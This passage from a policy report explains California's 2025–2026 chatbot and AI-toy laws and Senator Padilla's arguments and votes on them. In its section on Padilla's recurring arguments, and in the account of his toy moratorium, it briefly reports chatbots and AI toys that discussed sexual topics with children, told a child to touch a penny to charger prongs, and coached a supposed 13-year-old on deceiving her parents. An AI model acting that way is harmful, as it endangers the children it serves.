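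Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A harmed child, or a parent acting for the child, can also sue, but only over violations of the duties on crisis response, safeguards, default settings, AI notices and harmful outputs. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Plaintiffs can recover actual damages, but there is no guaranteed minimum like the one in SB 243. WilmerHale found no other private right of action among the session's AI and privacy bills.

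### One user under both laws

A hypothetical 15-year-old in Chula Vista opens a chatbot app at 4 p.m. and wants to talk until 8.

Under SB 243, which took effect in 2026, a chatbot operator that knows a user is a minor must tell the user that they are talking to AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. The user can ignore the reminder. If a minor has claimed to be 19 and the operator doesn't know otherwise, the operator doesn't have to provide the reminders or limit sexual content. Operators must refer users who write about suicide to a crisis line, regardless of age.

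From July 2027, her phone sends the app her age range, 13 to 15. The default settings limit her to one hour at a time and two hours a day, so she cannot keep talking until 8. The chatbot sends her no push notifications and doesn't use earlier conversations in new ones. These defaults stay in place unless her parents link an account to hers and change them. Because she is under 16, they can also shut off her access.

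If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat that a user will harm themselves, it must notify a linked parent or give the user a direct way to reach a crisis line. It should not notify the parent if doing so would put the user at risk of serious harm.

Much of this depends on the age entered when someone set up the phone. If a child uses a parent's old phone that still has an adult's account, the app may treat her as an adult. The operator could also exclude children. It would then have to establish users' ages and publish how it does so, but most of the other duties would not apply.

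SB 1119 repeals SB 243's special duties to known minors on January 1, 2027, but most of their replacements don't start until July 1. For those six months, neither law requires the three-hour reminders or SB 243's limits on sexual content for minors. The suicide and self-harm protocol stays in force because it covers users of all ages.

### The toy moratorium

Newsom signed SB 867 on the same day as Adam's Law. Until January 1, 2031, SB 867 bans the manufacture and sale of toys that include a companion chatbot. The law, published in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. Earlier versions set the age at 18, and Padilla's office gave both ages in the same press release.

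That release, the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, cited researchers who had found AI toys discussing sexual topics in depth and telling children where to find knives and matches. Padilla said the bill "hits the pause button" while the state worked out proper protections. An analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also gave Sewell Setzer's death as a reason for the moratorium. The toy tests are better evidence, since Setzer was a teenager using a chatbot rather than a small child using a toy.

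The advocacy group Children Now sponsored the bill, and the Civil Justice Association of California and the California Retailers Association opposed it, according to the California Legislature's *SB 867 (Padilla)*. A moratorium like this also bans useful products. A doll that helps a child practice a second language would be illegal if it could hold human-like conversations and sustain a relationship, however carefully its maker had tested it. SB 1119 allows chatbots for children on certain conditions, and lawmakers could have taken the same approach to toys. The best defense of SB 867 is that it is temporary and does not cover simpler talking toys.

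The law is also the kind of outright ban Newsom had feared from AB 1064, but it covers a small class of products, and children can still use chatbots on a phone or computer. The law passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1.

### AI therapy and the end of SB 300

SB 903 would have limited the use of AI in psychotherapy. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) would have banned advertising a companion chatbot as a therapist. Therapists could have used AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but would have needed the patient's consent before using it to record or transcribe a session. A licensed professional would have had to review and approve any diagnosis, treatment plan or therapeutic decision the AI produced. The same rule would have applied to direct therapeutic conversations with patients, unless the US Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared the tool for that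 purpose and the tool met federal health privacy rules.

Padilla's office quoted him as saying that AI could be a tool for licensed professionals but "cannot be the professional itself." A strict version of that principle might have kept people who can't find or afford a therapist from getting help. SB 903 partly addressed this by exempting peer support and general wellness guidance, and AI could still have given standard screening questionnaires and sent the scores to a professional.

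The Assembly passed SB 903 by 74 to 1 and the Senate approved the final text 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Newsom vetoed it on September 30, as he had vetoed SB 892 in 2024. Part of the bill's approach remains in Adam's Law, which requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from diagnosing or treating children, with an exception for regulated medical devices.

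SB 300 was meant to close a gap in SB 243, whose limits on sexual content covered images and direct encouragement but not sexual conversation in general. It would have prohibited chatbot platforms from producing sexually explicit material for children or facilitating its exchange, and passed the Senate 38 to 0 in January 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *California Senate Approves Limits on AI-Generated Sexual Content* (2026) reported. On August 30, the day before the session ended, Assemblymember Aguiar-Curry had it moved to the inactive file, a list of bills set aside without a vote, according to CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026).

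Adam's Law also restricts sexual material for child users, so it probably made SB 300 unnecessary. LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026) shows that Padilla had AB 2023, an Assembly bill on the same subject as Adam's Law, put on the Senate's inactive file that same day. This left SB 1119 as the only bill carrying the agreement.

### Outcomes and enforcement

| Bill | Subject | Last Senate vote | Last Assembly vote | Outcome |
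|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Companion chatbots | 33–3 | 59–1 | Signed October 13, 2025; in force since January 1, 2026 |
| SB 300 | Sexual content for minors | 38–0 | No floor vote | Inactive file, August 30, 2026 |
| SB 867 | Chatbots in toys | 39–0 | 74–1 | Signed September 10, 2026; expires January 1, 2031 |
| SB 903 | AI in psychotherapy | 40–0 | 74–1 | Vetoed September 30, 2026 |
| SB 1119 | Children's safety | 39–0 | 64–4 | Signed September 10, 2026; most duties start July 1, 2027 |

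Little public evidence exists so far of how well operators have complied with SB 243, or of anyone using it in court. The lawsuit over Setzer's death began before the law existed. Operators have had to publish their self-harm protocols since January 2026, so outsiders can check whether a company has one but not how often it works. The first crisis referral counts are due in July 2027, and the Attorney General has until January 1, 2028, to open a public system for complaints about companion chatbots.

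## What Padilla says about AI and how he came to legislate on it

Most of Padilla's recorded statements on AI come from press releases, which his office writes to win support for a bill. Staff may draft the quotations in them, and some of the wording looks reused. In *Senator Padilla Introduces Artificial Intelligence Package*, which his office published on January 3, 2024, he said that ethical, safe standards were in concert with California's heritage of technological vision, "not in opposition." He used nearly the same sentence about the California AI Bill of Rights in February 2025, according to his campaign's *Latest News*. He said that California families were "already struggling with rising utility bills" when discussing SB 57 in October 2025, and again when discussing the data center bills that inewsource (2026) covered in January.

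The releases are good evidence of the positions Padilla is willing to endorse publicly. Interviews better show how he argues, especially the long one of January 14, 2026, in KPBS's *State bill wants to ban toys with AI chatbots* (2026).

### Recurring arguments

Padilla has compared AI to social media since his first AI bills. In the January 2024 release, he said lawmakers had trusted "tech titans" to act responsibly and had "completely abdicated" their duty to create safeguards. Two years later, he told KPBS the country had missed its chance with social media but still had one with AI, which he called the most significant technological advance since the Industrial Revolution. He repeated the comparison in April 2026 while promoting Adam's Law in another release from his office, *Nation's Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*.

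The comparison is a reason to act early, but it doesn't show what lawmakers should do. Padilla has used it to support rules on both state contracts and chatbots. Acting early also means acting with less knowledge, and the legislature voted to replace SB 243's special duties to minors less than a year after Newsom signed the bill. Padilla has always described that law as a first step, which partly answers this objection.

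He also argues that companies profit from holding young people's attention. On the Senate floor in September 2025, just before SB 243 passed, he said the industry had an incentive to do so "at the expense of their real world relationships." In July, the bill would have required operators to avoid addictive tricks and unpredictable rewards, according to StateScoop's *Citing risk to kids, California bill targets controversial AI 'companion' chatbots* (2025), but that requirement was gone by the time he spoke. On this issue, the signed law requires only that known minors be reminded to take breaks. Adam's Law, with its default time limits and rule against excessive flattery, addresses his concern more directly.

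Some of Padilla's examples support a different concern, about dangerous answers that a chatbot could give even without addictive features. In a statement printed by California Globe, he described an AI bot that told a 10-year-old girl to touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a charger. He also described researchers who posed as a 13-year-old girl and received instructions on lying to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man.

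Padilla regularly says that AI is useful. He told KPBS that the choice between innovation and regulation was false, and in January 2026 he said of his toy moratorium, "This is not an anti-technology bill," according to Axios' *A California lawmaker looks to ban AI chatbots in toys*. He is less persuasive when opponents raise a specific problem. At a press conference on July 8, 2025, a reporter asked him about TechNet's objections that SB 243 defined companion chatbots too broadly and required annual reports that were too costly. Padilla answered that the state could keep AI's benefits and still protect vulnerable people. He did not address the definition, which lawmakers later narrowed.

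Padilla has set a stricter standard for AI toys. In *New Study of AI Toys Highlights Need for Padilla's Proposed Moratorium*, a January 2026 release from his office, he said he wanted to stop sales "until they are proven safe for kids." SB 867 instead bans the toys until 2031, even if a maker shows sooner that one is safe, and then lets the ban expire even if nobody has.

In 2024 Padilla also called AI "a public good" and wanted public investment to keep a few billionaires from controlling it. His office compared such spending to building roads and bridges, and warned that universities could not match what private companies spent on research. He tried to act on this with SB 893, the research hub bill. His later press releases about chatbots focus on harm to users and hardly mention ownership.

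His view of AI in the professions comes mainly from the therapy bill. In *Senator Padilla Introduces Protections from Dangerous AI Therapy Products*, a January 21, 2026 release from his office, he said AI was "not fit to take over the job of human therapists" because it could not replicate their skills and training. The release lists clinicians' concerns, such as missed tone of voice and incorrect treatment recommendations, but does not compare patients' results with and without AI. Three associations representing therapists and mental health providers, whose members compete with AI therapy products, co-sponsored the bill. The head of one, the California Psychological Association, made a stronger argument, that licensed professionals are trained, regulated and responsible for their patients. That would still be a reason for human oversight even if AI became as skilled as a therapist.

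Padilla had approached the subject more cautiously a year earlier. His SB 579 would have had a state working group study the role of AI in mental health care, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

### Congress, the president and a ballot initiative

In May 2024 Padilla was complaining that Congress would not lead on AI, according to Government Technology's *CA Legislation Would Create AI Risk Standard, Research Hub*. By late 2025 he was more worried that the federal government would stop states from acting.

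In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against an attempt to block state AI laws, but President Trump asked Congress to consider blocking them again, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). On November 19, Senator Steve Padilla's office published a release whose title condemned Trump's "latest lawless effort" to meddle in California's affairs.

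On December 11, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to identify burdensome state AI laws and pressure states by suing them or withholding money, such as broadband funding, according to PBS News's *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states*. Four days later, in a letter led by State Senator Scott Wiener, 20 Democratic state legislators, including Padilla, asked California's members of Congress to oppose any federal bill that would override the state's AI laws, according to KFI AM 640's *California Lawmakers Urge Congress to Protect State AI Laws* (2025).

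When KPBS asked Padilla about the order in January, he called it "performative" and said he was not spending much energy on it. He argued that a federal executive order had no force of law in California. He was right that a president cannot repeal a state law by order, but this order works through lawsuits and funding, which can make a state law costly to keep. Padilla did not discuss either. Congress could override state law directly, so it was reasonable for him to take that possibility more seriously.

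The order also calls for recommendations to Congress that would leave some subjects to the states. These include child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' purchase and use of AI, according to the Daily Herald's *What Utah leaders say about Trump's preemption on AI state regulations*. Padilla has written bills on all three.

The exemption for child safety limits only what the administration will ask Congress to pass and does not apply to the order's enforcement against states, according to a commentary published by the National Education Policy Center. The Justice Department could still challenge SB 243 or Adam's Law. Even an exemption that Congress wrote into law might not protect all of SB 243, because its suicide and self-harm protocol also covers adults.

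Padilla saw a similar threat within California. OpenAI had announced a ballot initiative that borrowed SB 243's language and, by his office's account, would have written it into the state constitution. Lawmakers would then have needed a two-thirds vote in both chambers to add further chatbot protections. In *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections*, which his office published on December 10, 2025, Padilla said he was "disgusted" and accused the company of hijacking his law.

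His tone was very different a month later, after OpenAI and Common Sense Media agreed on a stronger joint proposal. He called the agreement "a significant breakthrough" and thanked both organizations in *Senator Padilla Applauds Progress on Chatbot Regulations*, from his office. He still opposed a constitutional amendment, because the technology was changing quickly and the law would need to change with it, and wanted the legislature to hold public hearings instead. His argument against an amendment is good, but he also had an interest in the outcome, since an amendment would have made it harder for him to revise his own law.

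### Catastrophic risk and the votes on SB 1047 and SB 53

Padilla's AI bills mostly concern harm to particular groups, such as children, patients and electricity customers. Two bills by Wiener dealt with catastrophic risk from frontier models, the largest and most powerful AI systems. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to safeguard against catastrophic harm. SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage such risks and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of some of their risk assessments. It also protects employees who report serious dangers.

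Padilla voted for SB 53 at least twice. The Governmental Organization Committee, which he chaired, approved it 13 to 0 on March 25, 2025, with Padilla in favor, according to the roll call in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). He voted for it again on May 28, when the Senate passed it 37 to 0, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29 to 8 on September 13, but the California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) lists only the totals, so Padilla's position on the final text is unconfirmed.

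Padilla's two recorded votes are weak evidence of what he thinks about catastrophic risk. The March version of the bill protected whistleblowers and created a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and startups, but did not yet require companies to publish safety frameworks. CalCompute was similar to the research hub in Padilla's SB 893, so he had a reason to vote for the bill whatever he thought of the danger from frontier models. The committee had also received no letters opposing it.

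Padilla's vote on SB 1047 is also unconfirmed. The committee analysis of SB 53 describes the veto of SB 1047 but does not list how each senator voted on the bill.

Padilla has made no clear public statement on catastrophic risk. In a January 2024 release, he warned of "terrible consequences" without safeguards but did not say what those consequences would be. He did not raise the subject in his January 2026 interviews with KPBS and Axios, which were mainly about toys and chatbots. In February 2024, his office published a release on policymakers and "AI safety," a term that can refer to many dangers.

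### How he came to AI

Padilla's closest known work to AI before January 2024 was on social media. In March 2023 he proposed SB 764, which would have barred platforms from targeting content at minors in ways that put engagement ahead of their safety, health and well-being, according to Micheli's *SB 764* (2023). That December he announced plans to turn it into a bill on child influencers' earnings. People whose online content featured minors at least 30 percent of the time would have to put part of the income in trust, according to *Senator Padilla Introduces Child Content Creator Rights Act*, from Padilla's office. About two weeks later he introduced his first AI bills.

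The lesson of social media is therefore the best supported explanation. Padilla gives it himself, including on the day he announced his first AI bills, and he had tried to regulate the platforms nine months before. But it doesn't explain why those first AI bills were about state contracts and research, when SB 764 was about children. He also blamed lawmakers for failing to regulate social media just after he had dropped his own attempt to restrict how platforms target minors. His reasons for dropping it are unclear.

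Padilla told KPBS that he introduced SB 243 because disturbing examples of people being harmed were beginning to appear, and he described the death of Megan Garcia's son.

When Padilla explained his concern about AI toys to KPBS and Axios, he spoke as a parent and grandfather and did not mention his police work. His police career lasted 13 years, according to The Climate Center's *Senator Steve Padilla*. He had specialized in child abuse as a detective, which may have influenced his bills on children, but any link between that work and his chatbot laws is an inference. The police work came long before the bills, he had been a senator for a year before he wrote an AI bill, and his first two AI bills had little to do with children.

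His committee posts explain less about how he came to legislate on AI, and he doesn't cite them as a reason in these releases and interviews. He joined the Governmental Organization Committee in 2023, and its work on state technology could have interested him in AI purchasing, but he became chair only after his first AI bills had failed. By August 2026 he also sat on the Senate's privacy and technology committee, according to GovBuddy's *Stephen Padilla*. That was too late to explain bills he had been writing since 2024, though his work on AI may have helped him get the seat.

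Later, in November 2025, Imperial County approved a data center project, and officials in the city of Imperial sued. At the start of December, Padilla wrote to the county supervisors asking them to explain the project's CEQA exemption (Padilla, 2025). *Senator Padilla Calls for Public Input and Review*, from his office, announced the letter and promised a bill on data center standards in January.

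So Padilla himself connected the dispute to his 2026 data center bills, and the dates fit. The dispute can't explain SB 892, SB 893 or SB 243. It also can't explain SB 57, the law on data center costs, because Newsom signed it a month before the county acted. SB 57 more likely came from an older interest in the electricity grid. In February 2023, almost a year before his first AI bills, Padilla introduced a bill to speed up the approval of power transmission projects. He may have come to data centers through electricity rather than AI, although that too is an inference from the dates.

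He has also linked the dispute to his years in local government. "I've worked in land use and the public space for decades," he told KPBS (2026) in February, adding that the county's response was "not how you do business." The five county supervisors disagreed, writing to him that county staff had met with his office in December and answered its questions about the development process in detail.
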